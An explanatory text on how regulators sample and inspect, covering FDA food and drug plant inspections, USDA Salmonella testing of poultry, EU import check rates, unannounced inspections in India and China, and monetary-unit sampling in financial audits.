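Tax authorities select only returns to audit, but food regulators can inspect the plant that makes a food or test the food itself. The two checks find different problems. An inspector who walks through a plant and reads its records may notice a leaking roof, dirty equipment or a missing safety plan before any of them causes contamination. But the inspector sees only a few days of production, and a tidy plant can still ship contaminated food. A laboratory test can detect bacteria in a sample even if nobody knows how they got there, but a clean result provides little information about other batches.

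Two US agencies divide the work of food safety inspection. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees nearly 80% of the food supply and relies heavily on plant inspections. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) covers meat, poultry and some egg products, and it regularly tests raw poultry for Salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning.

### Inspection intervals for food plants

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 sets a minimum inspection frequency for every domestic food plant that must register with the FDA. These rules are in the U.S. Code's *Targeting of inspection resources for domestic facilities, foreign facilities*, which requires the FDA to inspect high-risk plants at least once every three years and all others at least once every five. Risk factors include the type of food, the plant's compliance history and the quality of its own safety controls. A later law requires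 annual inspections of infant formula makers.

The FDA turns these factors into a short series of tests, which its software applies to all registered plants every two weeks. A plant is high-risk if, in the past five years, it has had a serious inspection failure, a major recall, a sample that failed laboratory testing, a link to an outbreak or an enforcement action. A plant with none of these is still high-risk if it handles a type of food with known safety problems, unless its last two inspections both took place within the past six years and found no significant violations. About 22% of the roughly 72,000 domestic plants that handle human food are high-risk.

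As in Harrington's model, a plant's record affects how often it can expect an inspection. But the incentive is much weaker here, because the minimum rate rises only from a fifth of plants a year to a third, whereas the rate in the earlier example rose fourfold. A plant that fails an inspection may have more to fear from a recall or an enforcement action than from the shorter interval.

Fixed intervals guarantee that every plant is eventually inspected, which purely risk-based selection does not. They also make inspections more predictable. The FDA does not announce domestic visits and can return early, but a plant that passed an inspection last year can reasonably guess that the next one will not come soon. Inspecting a few extra plants at random each year would make that guess less reliable.

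### Missed targets in the United States and abroad

GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, published in January 2025, found that the FDA had not met its domestic inspection targets in any year since fiscal 2018. It came close in the first two years, missing about 7% of the high-risk plants due in fiscal 2019, but then fell far behind.

| | High-risk plants | Other plants |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic plants at the end of fiscal 2023 | about 17,000 | about 58,000 |
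| Maximum interval between inspections | 3 years | 5 years |
| Share of due plants missed in fiscal 2020 | 40% | 38% |
| Share of due plants missed in fiscal 2021 | 49% | 74% |
| Average cost of an inspection | $28,600 | $14,900 |

FDA officials blamed the missed inspections on a 35-day government shutdown in fiscal 2019 and then the COVID-19 pandemic, which stopped most visits. Missed inspections are added to the next year's target, so the backlog persisted after travel resumed. Meeting the inspection intervals alone takes about 17,000 inspections a year. States carry out some of these under contract, but in July 2024 the FDA had only 432 food investigators for all its domestic and foreign work. Nearly a quarter were already eligible to retire, and a replacement takes about two years to train. Outbreaks also pull investigators away from routine visits.

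The FDA concluded that it did not have enough staff to clear the backlog while keeping its normal schedule. From fiscal 2024 it gave itself one more year to inspect lower-risk plants it had never visited and two more years to inspect lower-risk plants it had visited before. It still reports its performance against the original dates, so the extension does not hide the shortfall.

Even the published coverage overstates how many plants the FDA examines. Nearly a third of the domestic inspections it counted towards its targets between fiscal 2018 and 2023 were failed attempts, in which the investigator found the plant idle or out of business. These visits help correct the register, which changes constantly, but they don't show how a working plant makes food. The FDA has since introduced procedures for checking that a plant is operating before an investigator sets out, according to the updates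 to GAO's *Food Safety* (2025). Besides its registration database, it also uses a second inventory that includes plants whose registration lapsed and plants that never registered.

The shortfall is much larger abroad. The 2011 law required 600 foreign inspections in the first year and at least twice the previous year's number in each of the next five, which comes to 19,200 a year by 2016. The FDA treats that target as still in force, though its officials call it unachievable. From fiscal 2018 to 2023, it averaged 917 inspections a year, enough to cover about 0.7% of the roughly 125,000 foreign plants. Its highest annual total was 1,727, in fiscal 2019. At an average of $38,700 each, 19,200 inspections would cost about $740 million a year.

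In 2023 the FDA calculated that 4,695 foreign inspections a year would work best alongside its other safety programmes. It also lacked the staff for that many, did not send the analysis to Congress and did not use the number in its planning. As of June 2026 it had set up a new group to work out how many foreign inspections it needs. Until the FDA settles on a number, its annual plans will depend on how many inspections its investigators can manage, with no measure of how much those inspections improve safety.

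Foreign inspections may also be more likely than domestic ones to miss violations, because the FDA usually announces them and plants have time to clean up. Advance notice also makes it more likely that a plant will be running when investigators arrive after a long and costly journey, and fewer than 2% of foreign inspections end as failed attempts. If a plant refuses a visit, the FDA can put it on a list of firms whose products the agency may turn away at the border.

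Foreign inspections have fallen again since GAO's review, dropping 17% in fiscal 2025 to 1,140, according to the Associated Press report *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026). The government had exempted inspectors from its job cuts but removed more than half of the staff who booked their travel, so inspectors had to make most of the arrangements themselves. *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025) reported that about two dozen current and former FDA officials blamed the staffing cuts for the decline.

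In July 2026 Taylor Farms, a large US salad producer, recalled products during an outbreak of cyclospora, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. About a month later, FDA investigators visited the Mexican farm that the agency suspected, for the first time since 2019. The agency had announced that a lettuce sample taken at the border contained the parasite, then retracted the result as faulty. It remains confident that the farm was the source, while Mexican authorities say they found no positive samples there. Perrone's account shows how little the FDA can learn about one foreign farm from rare visits and a fallible border test, though an earlier inspection might not have prevented the outbreak.

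### Salmonella sampling in poultry plants

The USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) repeatedly samples each poultry plant to judge how well the plant controls Salmonella. When the current standards were introduced, the trade magazine The National Provisioner reported that FSIS would sample large plants weekly. Inspectors can't always collect a sample on schedule, and in its sampling plan for fiscal 2024, FSIS names a lack of eligible product at the right time as one of the biggest obstacles.

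FSIS judges a plant on the share of its samples that tested positive over the most recent 52 weeks. FSIS's *Performance Standards* (2021), a directive to its staff, gives these limits:

| Product | Positive samples allowed | Maximum share positive |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken carcasses | 5 of 51 | 9.8% |
| Turkey carcasses | 4 of 56 | 7.1% |
| Chicken parts | 8 of 52 | 15.4% |
| Ground and similar chicken products | 13 of 52 | 25% |
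| Ground and similar turkey products | 7 of 52 | 13.5% |

A plant is in category 1 if its share of positive samples is no more than half the maximum allowed, and in category 2 if the share is between half and the maximum. A plant above the maximum fails and is in category 3. Because the rule uses a percentage, the category depends on the number of samples as well as the number of positives. *Salmonella Pathogen Reduction Performance Standard* (2019), an explanation by the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade body, points out that four positive chicken carcasses put a plant in category 2 if FSIS took 52 samples, but in category 3 if it took 32.

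Chance affects the result even with a full year of samples. If samples are independent, a plant where 15% of carcasses would test positive, about one and a half times the limit, has roughly a 20% chance of passing on 51 samples. A plant with a true rate of 5% has about a 4% chance of failing. These error rates are reasonable for deciding which plants need attention but would be a weak basis for closing one.

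FSIS only warns the managers of a category 2 plant. A category 3 plant must take corrective action, and FSIS normally collects 16 more samples, starting about 30 days after the alert, and evaluates the plant's controls. FSIS staff may not suspend operations solely because a plant exceeded the limit, but they can act if they also find, for example, that its safety system is inadequate. They must consider further enforcement if, after 90 days, the plant has not taken corrective action and is still in category 3. Meanwhile, the plant can usually keep selling the product, because FSIS does not generally treat Salmonella in raw poultry as making it unlawful to sell.

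FSIS posts each plant's category online, so a failing plant faces publicity (FSIS *Constituent Update*, 2026). That penalty depends on accurate records. In January 2026, FSIS disclosed that it had left about 1,100 routine poultry samples out of its counts, so some of the categories it had published were based on inaccurate data (FSIS, 2026).

In August 2024, the USDA proposed tougher rules that would have banned the sale of raw poultry with more than a set concentration of Salmonella, or with any detectable amount of the most dangerous strains (CIDRAP, *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*). The current limits are based on the number of positive samples, regardless of how many bacteria each contains, so a plant with a few heavily contaminated birds can pass while one with many lightly contaminated birds fails. FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025 (FSIS, *Salmonella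 Framework for Raw Poultry Products*, 2025).

In June 2026 FSIS announced a voluntary pilot instead. Plants can measure whether Salmonella is present, and how much, at several points during processing, and in return may ask to do less of their own carcass sampling, according to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026). The pilot also shortens the 52-week window to as little as 13 weeks, according to ProFood World, another trade publication. A shorter window reveals a change at the plant sooner, but chance has more effect on the plant's category. With one sample a week and the same limit for chicken carcasses, a plant with a true rate of 5% would fail a 13-week window about 14% of the time.

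The National Chicken Council's *NCC Comments to FSIS Docket No. FSIS 2025 0179* (2026) argues that the existing system works because FSIS has found Salmonella in fewer samples since the standards began. The decline is encouraging, but the council represents the companies FSIS regulates, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of sampling from the effects of other changes in the industry. Fewer positive samples also don't prove that fewer people became ill.

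### Import screening and adjustable check rates

Border officials receive far more shipments than they can open. In fiscal 2025, the FDA reviewed nearly 75 million import lines, each a single product within a shipment, and collected more than 25,000 samples (FDA, 2026). These totals include food, drugs, medical devices and other goods. Even if every sample had come from an import, the FDA would have sampled about one line in 3,000.

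The FDA therefore uses software called PREDICT to score each line for risk, based on information such as the product, its origin, past test results and the compliance history of the companies involved. The software can clear low-risk lines automatically, while staff review others and decide which to examine. GAO reported in 2016 that the FDA physically examined about 1% of imported food. This approach combines a quick check of everything with a labor-intensive check of very little, much as the IRS matches documents for most returns and audits a few. But a customs declaration comes from a party that wants the goods admitted, so it is less trustworthy than an employer's report of wages.

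The European Union fixes the check rate in law for certain foods of non-animal origin with a known problem, such as pesticide residues on a fruit from a particular country. Under Implementing Regulation 2019/1793, border posts check the documents of every listed consignment and physically check a set percentage, for example 10%, 20% or 50%. The European Commission reviews the list at least every six months. It can raise the rate if too many consignments fail, and lower the rate or take the product off the list if results improve. For more serious problems, it can suspend imports or require the exporting country to certify each consignment. An earlier version of the rule, from 2009, required officials to choose consignments in a way traders could not predict.

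Rates this high deter regular exporters. If border posts select 20% of consignments at random, an exporter that sends 20 bad ones has about a 99% chance that officials will select at least one, although the test may still miss the problem. But the rate applies to everyone who ships that product from that country. A careful exporter can face more checks because of a careless competitor, and gains only part of the benefit when its own shipments pass.

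Under EU rules for meat, dairy and other animal products, border posts also check an individual producer's consignments more intensively after a suspected fraud or a serious or repeated breach. The extra checks continue until at least ten consignments in a row have passed. This is closer to Harrington's scheme, because the producer's own results determine when the extra checks end.

### How inspectors' schedules affect what they find

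Food inspectors, like tax examiners, differ in how much they find, and the same inspector may find less at some times of day than at others. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food safety inspections in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors cited fewer violations the longer they had already been inspecting that day, and when a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. They cited more after visiting a business with poor or worsening compliance, which suggests that a bad visit made them more alert at the next one.

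A clean report from a late visit is therefore weaker evidence than one from an early visit. An agency could limit how many inspections each inspector does in a day, or send inspectors to high-risk businesses first. But if inspectors always visit high-risk businesses first, they will be tired when they reach the low-risk ones and will miss more violations there, which will make the gap between the two groups look larger than it is. An agency that uses random inspections to measure prevalence should spread them across inspectors and times of day.

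Differences between inspectors can also distort a model that learns from their findings. In 2014 Chicago developed a model to rank restaurants and other food businesses by their chance of a critical violation, the most serious kind. Its inputs included past violations, the time since the last inspection, nearby burglaries and sanitation complaints, the weather and the inspector assigned. The city tested the model on two months of past inspections. If inspectors had followed the model's order, they would have found 69% of the critical violations in the first month instead of 55%, and would have found them about a week earlier on average.

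This test only reordered the same inspections, so it could show that the model would find violations sooner but not that it would find more of them. It also assumed that an inspector would have found the same violations on a different day, although a kitchen can change within weeks. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2022) re-examined the model in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* and found that a restaurant could move up the list because its inspector tended to report more violations, even if its kitchen was no dirtier than others. Because inspectors work in different areas, some parts of the city benefited more than others from earlier detection.

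Singh and colleagues tried several ways of retraining the model and of using its predictions to schedule inspections. Changing the schedule produced better results than retraining. An inspectorate therefore has reason to examine who gets inspected and when, as well as how accurately its model predicts. Assigning inspectors at random for at least part of the work would also help show whether a high score reflects the business or the inspector.

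### Published hygiene grades

Inspection results can influence a business through its customers as well as through fines. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade card based on their hygiene inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by an estimated 20% compared with the rest of California. The study became a standard example of how publishing information can improve safety without more inspections or larger fines.

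The health result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest Salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began. Illness then fell back towards normal, which made the grade cards look effective. Using the same method, they also found an apparent improvement in other southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading.

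Published grades may affect where people eat and how restaurants prepare for inspections. But higher scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, because inspectors may become more lenient when a low grade can drive customers away. An authority that publishes grades therefore needs an outcome measure that its inspectors don't produce, and enough years of data to tell a real improvement from the end of an outbreak.

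### Inspecting the process as well as the product

Product sampling is a poor way to find contamination that is rare and unevenly spread. If one packet in 1,000 contains a dangerous bacterium, a random sample of 60 packets has only about a 6% chance of including a contaminated one. Reaching 95% would take about 3,000 packets, and testing usually destroys the packet. If the contamination came from equipment that was dirty for an hour, samples from the rest of the day would miss it.

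Regulators therefore also require companies to control the process that keeps food safe. GAO's *Food Safety* (2026) describes how the 2011 law shifted the FDA from responding to outbreaks towards preventing them. Plants must identify hazards, put controls in place and keep a written safety plan. In a dairy, for example, an inspector can check whether the heating equipment works and whether its records show that every batch reached the required temperature. One review of those records can cover far more milk than laboratory samples.

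This only works if the company has identified the right hazards and keeps honest records. Product tests partially check both. When a poultry plant exceeds its Salmonella limit, FSIS examines why the plant's controls failed and compares the plant's own test results with the government's. A disagreement can reveal a weakness in the plant's testing that a review of its paperwork alone would miss.

It is less clear how much illness the new rules have prevented. By January 2026 the FDA had issued nine main rules under the 2011 law, but it had assessed them largely by monitoring whether companies complied with three of them. GAO found that the agency had no process for assessing whether the rules were achieving their purpose. High compliance would show that plants have written plans and follow them, but the plans could still miss the hazards that make people ill.

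## Inspection of medicine factories

Drug regulators rely on factory inspections even more than food regulators do. Nobody can tell by looking at a tablet whether it contains the right dose, and testing it in a laboratory destroys it. The FDA therefore sends investigators to check that factories follow *good manufacturing practice*, a set of rules on equipment, cleanliness, testing and records. The FDA ranks drug plants by risk and inspects as many as it can, whereas the law sets a maximum interval between inspections of food plants.

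### From a two-year interval to a ranking

US law once required the FDA to inspect every domestic drug plant every two years but set no interval for foreign ones. The FDA inspected foreign plants mostly when a company named them in an application for a new drug. According to GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022), only about 20% of foreign inspections in the late 1990s were *surveillance inspections*, routine checks of plants whose drugs are already on sale. Production was moving abroad, and by 2005 the FDA had more foreign drug plants to inspect than domestic ones, according to the journalist Katherine Eban (2019).

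In fiscal 2005 the FDA began choosing plants with a scoring system called the Site Selection Model. In 2012 Congress dropped the two-year inspection interval and told the FDA to inspect domestic and foreign plants on a single risk-based schedule, using mostly the criteria already in the model. The agency's drug centre, CDER, describes the system in a staff manual, *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (FDA, 2018). One goal of the system is to inspect plants with equal risk scores equally often.

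After the change, inspectors no longer had to visit a low-risk domestic plant just because two years had passed. The law also no longer guaranteed that they would return to a plant with a low score, so the FDA set its own limit of five years between inspections.

### How the Site Selection Model works

The FDA starts with a register of more than 4,000 plants that make finished medicines or active ingredients for the US market. The agency leaves out some sites, such as makers of inactive ingredients, and uses a separate process to select others, such as medical gas plants.

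Some foreign companies that don't sell to the United States still put their plants on the register, because customers elsewhere mistake registration for FDA approval. In fiscal 2017 and 2018, about 40% of the inspections assigned to the FDA's China office were of plants that turned out not to need one. Staff there then began calling every newly registered Chinese plant, and the share fell below 10% in fiscal 2019.

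Phone calls don't reveal plants that never registered. FDA officials told GAO they believe there are a substantial number of these, mainly makers of over-the-counter medicines and ingredients that reach the United States through another country. The model can't select these plants for inspection, no matter how high their risk.

For each plant on the register, the model combines a score for the facility, a score for its products and the time since its last inspection. The facility score reflects the type of site and its record with inspectors, including some foreign inspectors. The product score is higher for drugs that must be sterile, for example. The model also uses recalls, complaints and the number of patients exposed. In the FDA's example, a plant that has never been inspected and makes sterile drugs with a narrow margin between a safe and a harmful dose would probably rank above a plant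 with a well-known record that makes over-the-counter tablets.

Before finalizing the list, FDA staff remove plants that failed their last inspection badly enough to warrant regulatory action, because the agency reinspects those as part of enforcement. They also remove plants whose products the FDA is already stopping at the border. The FDA must inspect plants that have never had a surveillance inspection, or have gone five years without one, whatever their score. In fiscal 2020, it had about 4,200 plants on its register and enough staff for 1,500 surveillance inspections. It assigned 450 of those inspections to the mandatory plants and the other 1,050 to the plants with the highest scores.

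Like random selection, the rule for uninspected plants sends inspectors to places they would have skipped based on the score alone. But new and neglected plants are not typical of the rest, so their results can't be used to estimate how common violations are overall.

The procedure does not select plants at random, so the share of inspections that find serious problems depends heavily on why the FDA is inspecting. GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) reports that 13% of drug inspections received the most serious classification, *official action indicated*, in fiscal 2019, and 30% did in fiscal 2021. The number of such results had not risen, but the FDA was carrying out far fewer inspections during the pandemic, and more of them responded to a specific concern.

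The most contentious factor may be the compliance record of other plants in the same country or region. In fiscal 2021 the FDA began adjusting scores for plants in countries with high compliance rates, and a 2022 law added the record of a plant's country or region to the factors the FDA must consider. This helps when inspectors know little about the plant itself, but a careful manufacturer can face more inspections because of careless ones nearby, as food exporters can under the EU's check rates. A country's record also depends on how much inspectors could see there. For years the FDA gave plants in India and China advance notice of inspections, so those countries' records may look better than they should.

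### Coverage, backlog and staff losses

The table uses GAO's counts of FDA drug inspections. The counts include inspections before a drug's approval and in response to complaints, and some plants may have been inspected more than once, so the last column is an upper limit on coverage.

| Location | Inspections, fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2023 | Plants, January 2024 | 2023 inspections per 100 plants |
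|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 305 | 9 | 212 | 592 | 36 |
| China | 167 | 25 | 90 | 487 | 18 |
| Germany | 69 | 1 | 20 | 195 | 10 |
| All foreign countries | 977 | 59 | 621 | 2,763 | 22 |
| United States | 694 | 306 | 444 | 1,980 | 22 |
| Total | 1,671 | 365 | 1,065 | 4,743 | 22 |

The FDA now inspects foreign and domestic plants at about the same average rate, as Congress intended in 2012, but it made 36% fewer inspections in fiscal 2023 than in 2019. The pandemic had stopped most visits, and inspections became mandatory for the missed plants as they passed the five-year limit. These mandatory inspections made up 30% of planned surveillance inspections in fiscal 2020, 49% in 2021 and more than 80% in 2022. By then the FDA was choosing most plants by the time since their last inspection, and risk scores had very little effect on the choice.

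In fiscal 2024 the share of inspections going to higher-risk plants rose for the first time since the pandemic began, partly because the FDA planned shorter inspections at some low-risk sites. But current staffing leaves little room for risk-based selection. Visiting each of 4,743 plants once every five years takes about 950 inspections a year, and the FDA carried out 1,065 of all kinds in fiscal 2023.

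The main constraint on inspections is a shortage of experienced investigators. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 investigators into its general pool of about 230 posts and lost 105, most of them to other jobs within the agency. New investigators need two to three years before they can inspect foreign plants alone, and 36% of the pool had not reached that point. Officials told GAO that travel was the biggest reason for leaving, and described one investigator who traveled 41 hours to reach a Monday inspection in China. The FDA had considered requiring less travel but had no plan to do so, because that would immediately reduce the number of inspections. GAO points out that losing experienced investigators also reduces the number of inspections.

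The 2025 job cuts among support staff also affected drug inspections. MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025) reported that some long-serving investigators and leaders had left too. In March 2026 the FDA had just over 200 investigators for human and animal drugs and hoped to add about 45, according to *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026). GAO's overview *FDA* (2026) found that by December 2025 the FDA had not fully implemented most of GAO's recommendations on its staffing and other resources.

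### What unannounced inspections found in India

The FDA has long inspected US drug plants without warning, but it usually gave foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025), a presentation by an inspectorate official, explains that foreign plants got notice because investigators needed visas, translators and access to the site, and because a wasted trip was expensive, as with food plants.

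Notice also gave plants time to prepare false evidence. According to Eban, some Indian plants told employees in writing to create false records before an FDA visit. Companies helped arrange investigators' travel, hotel staff passed on their itineraries, and executives at different firms shared the information in a WhatsApp group.

In January 2014, the FDA's India office began giving plants one business day's notice or less. It planned one of the first visits to a plant owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy for a Monday, but an FDA official suspected that the plan had leaked and moved the visit to Sunday. Two investigators found dozens of workers backdating documents, and a notebook listing the documents they still had to forge. At another site, investigators found perfect records of sterility tests on samples that did not exist.

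In *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?* (New York Times, 2019), Eban calculated from FDA records that the rate of official action indicated rose by almost 60% under the initiative. If the plants and investigators were otherwise comparable, announced inspections had been finding only about five serious problems for every eight that unannounced ones found. But some of the increase may have come from better searching. Peter Baker, one of the investigators at the Ranbaxy plant, had started going straight to laboratory computers to look for hidden test results, and colleagues were learning the technique from him at around the same time.

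The FDA ended the initiative in the summer of 2015. According to GAO, the initiative lacked a proper protocol and criteria for evaluating the results, and the FDA wanted to analyse the data collected so far. Eban says the initiative conflicted with political pressure on the FDA to approve more low-cost medicines. The two explanations are compatible, but the lack of a protocol was a serious mistake, because a year and a half of unannounced visits produced striking discoveries but no reliable estimate of how much advance notice affects inspection results.

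### How notice lowers sensitivity

If an unannounced inspection catches 80% of violators, and a warning would allow half of those to hide the problem, an announced inspection catches only 40%. Extra inspections would make up for this only among violators who can't hide their problem in time. A plant that can forge its records within the notice period would still be unlikely to be caught.

Advance notice can also produce real improvements that don't last. Altaf Lal, who proposed the Indian initiative, told Eban, "You can't have the month of January as your good manufacturing month." A plant that cleans its sterile rooms before each visit is safer that week, but the inspector's report describes conditions that patients rarely benefit from.

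Inspectors can still find some problems when a factory has been warned of their visit. Before the initiative began, when the FDA still announced most foreign visits, Baker and a colleague caught an employee of the Indian company Wockhardt trying to smuggle out a bag of documents. The papers led Baker to discover that the plant had knowingly sold insulin containing metal fragments. A persistent investigator can partly make up for the harm done by advance notice, but a national programme should not rely on having one.

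### The second pilot and current policy

The FDA started a new pilot in India and China in March 2022, this time with a plan for evaluating it. The agency intends to compare the cost and investigators' observations of about 250 unannounced inspections with those of about 250 inspections announced at least eight weeks ahead. By May 2024 it had begun 142 inspections, 110 of them unannounced. An internal review of the first phase in India found only manageable practical problems. At two plants, for example, another country's regulator was already there when the investigators arrived.

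The comparison may still be hard to interpret. In the pilot, the FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced visit for safety, whereas most foreign inspections used to have one. If announced visits still have one, a difference in findings could come from the extra investigator. The pilot also counts an inspection as unannounced if the plant has up to 72 hours' warning, and one investigator told Eban of Indian plants, "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building." Some plants in the pilot get less than an hour's warning.

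In May 2025, without waiting for the results of its pilot, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants making food, medicines and other medical products. It said that it had found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, even though foreign plants had advance warning of inspections. The pilot was about 61% complete in October 2025 and 62% complete in March 2026.

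According to the FDA, the unannounced share of its India office's inspections rose from 47% in fiscal 2025 to 87% in fiscal 2026 up to the summer. In its China office, the share rose from 19% to 61% over the same period. But investigators based in these two offices carried out only about 11% of foreign drug inspections in 2019. Staff who fly in from the United States do most foreign inspections, and it is harder for them to arrive unannounced.

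### Do inspection results predict quality?

A risk score that relies on inspection results is useful only if plants that do badly in inspections also tend to make worse medicines. The FDA fitted a machine-learning model to ten years of inspection data to try to find which features of a plant go with quality problems. According to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Machine Learning Analysis Suggests Where To Look*, the model linked a site's complexity to its quality risk but missed problems related to devices. Such an analysis can improve the choice of plants to inspect, but it can't reveal defects that inspectors never recorded, and it may have the same problem with strict inspectors as Chicago's restaurant model.

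Drug inspectors seem to differ a great deal in how often they find problems. In 2024, leaders of a House of Representatives committee wrote to the FDA about an analysis of its inspections in India and China over the previous decade. Pharma Manufacturing reported that, among investigators with at least ten inspections in either country, some found problems in all or nearly all of the plants they visited, while others rarely found any. Baker, an FDA investigator, found fraudulent or deceptive data at 29 of 38 plants in India and 38 of 48 in China. Some of the variation could reflect which plants each person visited, since the FDA may send its most experienced staff to the most suspicious sites. Assigning inspectors to plants at random would show how much of the variation comes from the inspectors themselves.

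The FDA can also change a plant's classification after the inspection. Eban's records show that between 2013 and 2018 it downgraded more than 100 Indian plants from "official action indicated" to a category that leaves corrections to the company. A downgrade may be justified when a reviewer disagrees with the investigator or the plant has fixed the problem. But if the FDA downgrades a plant to keep a cheap medicine on the market, the plant's record will understate its risk when the FDA next ranks it.

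Testing medicines provides a check that doesn't depend on inspectors. In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would test more prescription drugs for impurities and other defects (Roy, 2026, *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*). Until then it had tested only a sample of drugs from time to time and had not regularly tested those from factories with serious violations. If the FDA tests drugs from factories that passed inspection as well as those that failed, it could measure how well inspections predict quality. Testing only suspicious drugs would find more defects but would not allow that comparison.

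### One-day inspections

In April 2026 the FDA began a pilot of one-day visits to lower-risk drug plants and to lower-risk sites in food, medical products and clinical research. The FDA (2026) reported about 46 visits by the end of that month, and in most of them investigators found nothing that required action. Investigators can extend a visit if they find something significant. They don't have to tell a company that the visit is planned for only a day, which preserves some of the deterrent effect of a full inspection.

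Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the agency was using AI to identify suitable low-risk sites. Richardson and Snow (2026), in *One Day at a Time*, point out that the agency has not disclosed which AI tools it uses, what data they draw on or where it sets the threshold for low risk. Secrecy about the exact score makes it harder for companies to game, but without these details outsiders can't judge whether the tool is accurate enough for choosing which sites get less scrutiny.

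Makary argued that shorter visits make the public safer overall because investigators can reach more sites. Whether this is right depends on how much they can find in a day. Suppose a full inspection takes five days and catches 80% of violators. Ignoring travel, five one-day visits take the same time, so at equally risky plants they catch more violators in total if a one-day visit catches more than 16% of violators. If every visit also requires two days of travel, the full inspection takes seven days and the short one three, and the threshold rises to 34%. Grouping several short visits into one trip would lower it.

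A day is enough to notice dirty equipment or a plant that is not making what it registered to make, but it is less suited to detecting fraud. Baker caught the Wockhardt employee on the second day. According to BioSpace, a full drug inspection covers at least four of six systems, such as production and laboratory controls, and an abbreviated one covers at least two. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that drug inspections can take weeks and involve thousands of pages of records. As in the arms-control model with two sites, spreading inspectors thinly works badly when they need to do a lot of groundwork before they learn much.

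The FDA chose sites where it expected few problems, so the clean results so far are only weak evidence of how well the pilot detects violations. It plans to measure how long visits last, how often investigators extend them and how useful the findings are, but none of these measures would reveal a violation that the investigator missed. To estimate how often this happens, the FDA could send a second team to fully inspect a random sample of the sites that passed. The FDA also intends to feed the pilot's results into its risk models, so counting a superficial visit as a clean inspection could lower a plant's risk score and delay its next full inspection.

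### Relying on other countries' inspectors

The FDA can also increase coverage by using other regulators' inspections. The 2012 law allowed it to make *mutual recognition agreements* with foreign regulators whose inspections meet US requirements, and it now has them with the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. When the model selects a plant in one of these countries, FDA staff first ask for the local regulator's latest report. They review the evidence and assign their own classification rather than adopting the regulator's verdict.

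The FDA substituted 29 such reports for its own inspections in fiscal 2018 and almost 200 in fiscal 2023, nearly a fifth as many as the inspections it carried out itself that year. This helps explain why it visited so few German plants. But it can't use a report that didn't cover the products it cares about. European regulators treat sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste as cosmetics, while the FDA regulates them as drugs. Reports from countries without an agreement take more work to assess, and one the FDA received was three pages long with few details.

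These agreements have added much less capacity in India and China, where the FDA most needs it. During the pandemic, the FDA began accepting reports of European inspections in other countries, but it used only about 30 in fiscal 2021 and fewer than five in fiscal 2023, because European inspectors were also travelling less. Because the FDA relies on European reports, its investigators make fewer trips to Europe, and a larger share of their foreign travel is now to India and China. Officials told GAO that these longer, harder journeys have added to the strain that drives investigators to leave.

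## Financial audits and the inspection of auditors

A listed company's accounts go through two rounds of sampling. First, the company hires an accounting firm, which examines some of its transactions and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) then examines some of that firm's audits. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget.

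Under this arrangement, private firms do most of the inspecting, and the companies they inspect pay them. This payment gives auditors a reason to please their clients, a conflict of interest that economists have studied among pollution auditors in India. The PCAOB's inspections are meant to encourage auditors to be strict.

### How auditors sample a company's transactions

An auditor looks for misstatements that are *material*, meaning large or important enough that a reasonable investor would probably care about them, and does not try to find every error. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of pre-tax profit, or $1.5 million for a company that earns $30 million. The SEC has warned against relying on a percentage alone, because even a small misstatement matters if it turns a loss into a profit. Errors in several accounts can add up, so the auditor sets a lower threshold for each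 account.

Suppose the company's books show that customers owe it $50 million, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of up to $1 million. In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditor draws individual dollars instead of invoices, and every dollar is equally likely to be drawn. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires about three draws for every $1 million in the account, or 150 in total. The auditor picks a random starting point within the first $333,333, takes every 333,333rd dollar after that, and checks the whole invoice containing each selected dollar. An invoice for $33,333 therefore has a 10% chance of being checked, and one for $333,333 or more is certain to be checked.

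If every sampled invoice is correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the overstatement is below $1 million. Suppose instead that the auditor finds that one customer owes $30,000 on an invoice recorded at $40,000. The error is a quarter of the recorded amount, so the auditor assumes the same error rate for the $333,333 that the invoice represents, which gives an estimated overstatement of about $83,000. With an allowance for sampling error, the upper limit rises to about $1.15 million. That is more than the auditor can tolerate, so it has to test more invoices or get the company to correct the figure.

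The method is good at catching inflated assets because an inflated invoice contains more dollars and is more likely to be selected. But it is poor at catching amounts that are too low, and a debt left out of the company's books has no chance of selection, just as an unregistered drug plant has no chance of an FDA inspection. Auditors look for missing debts in other ways, such as by checking payments made after year-end.

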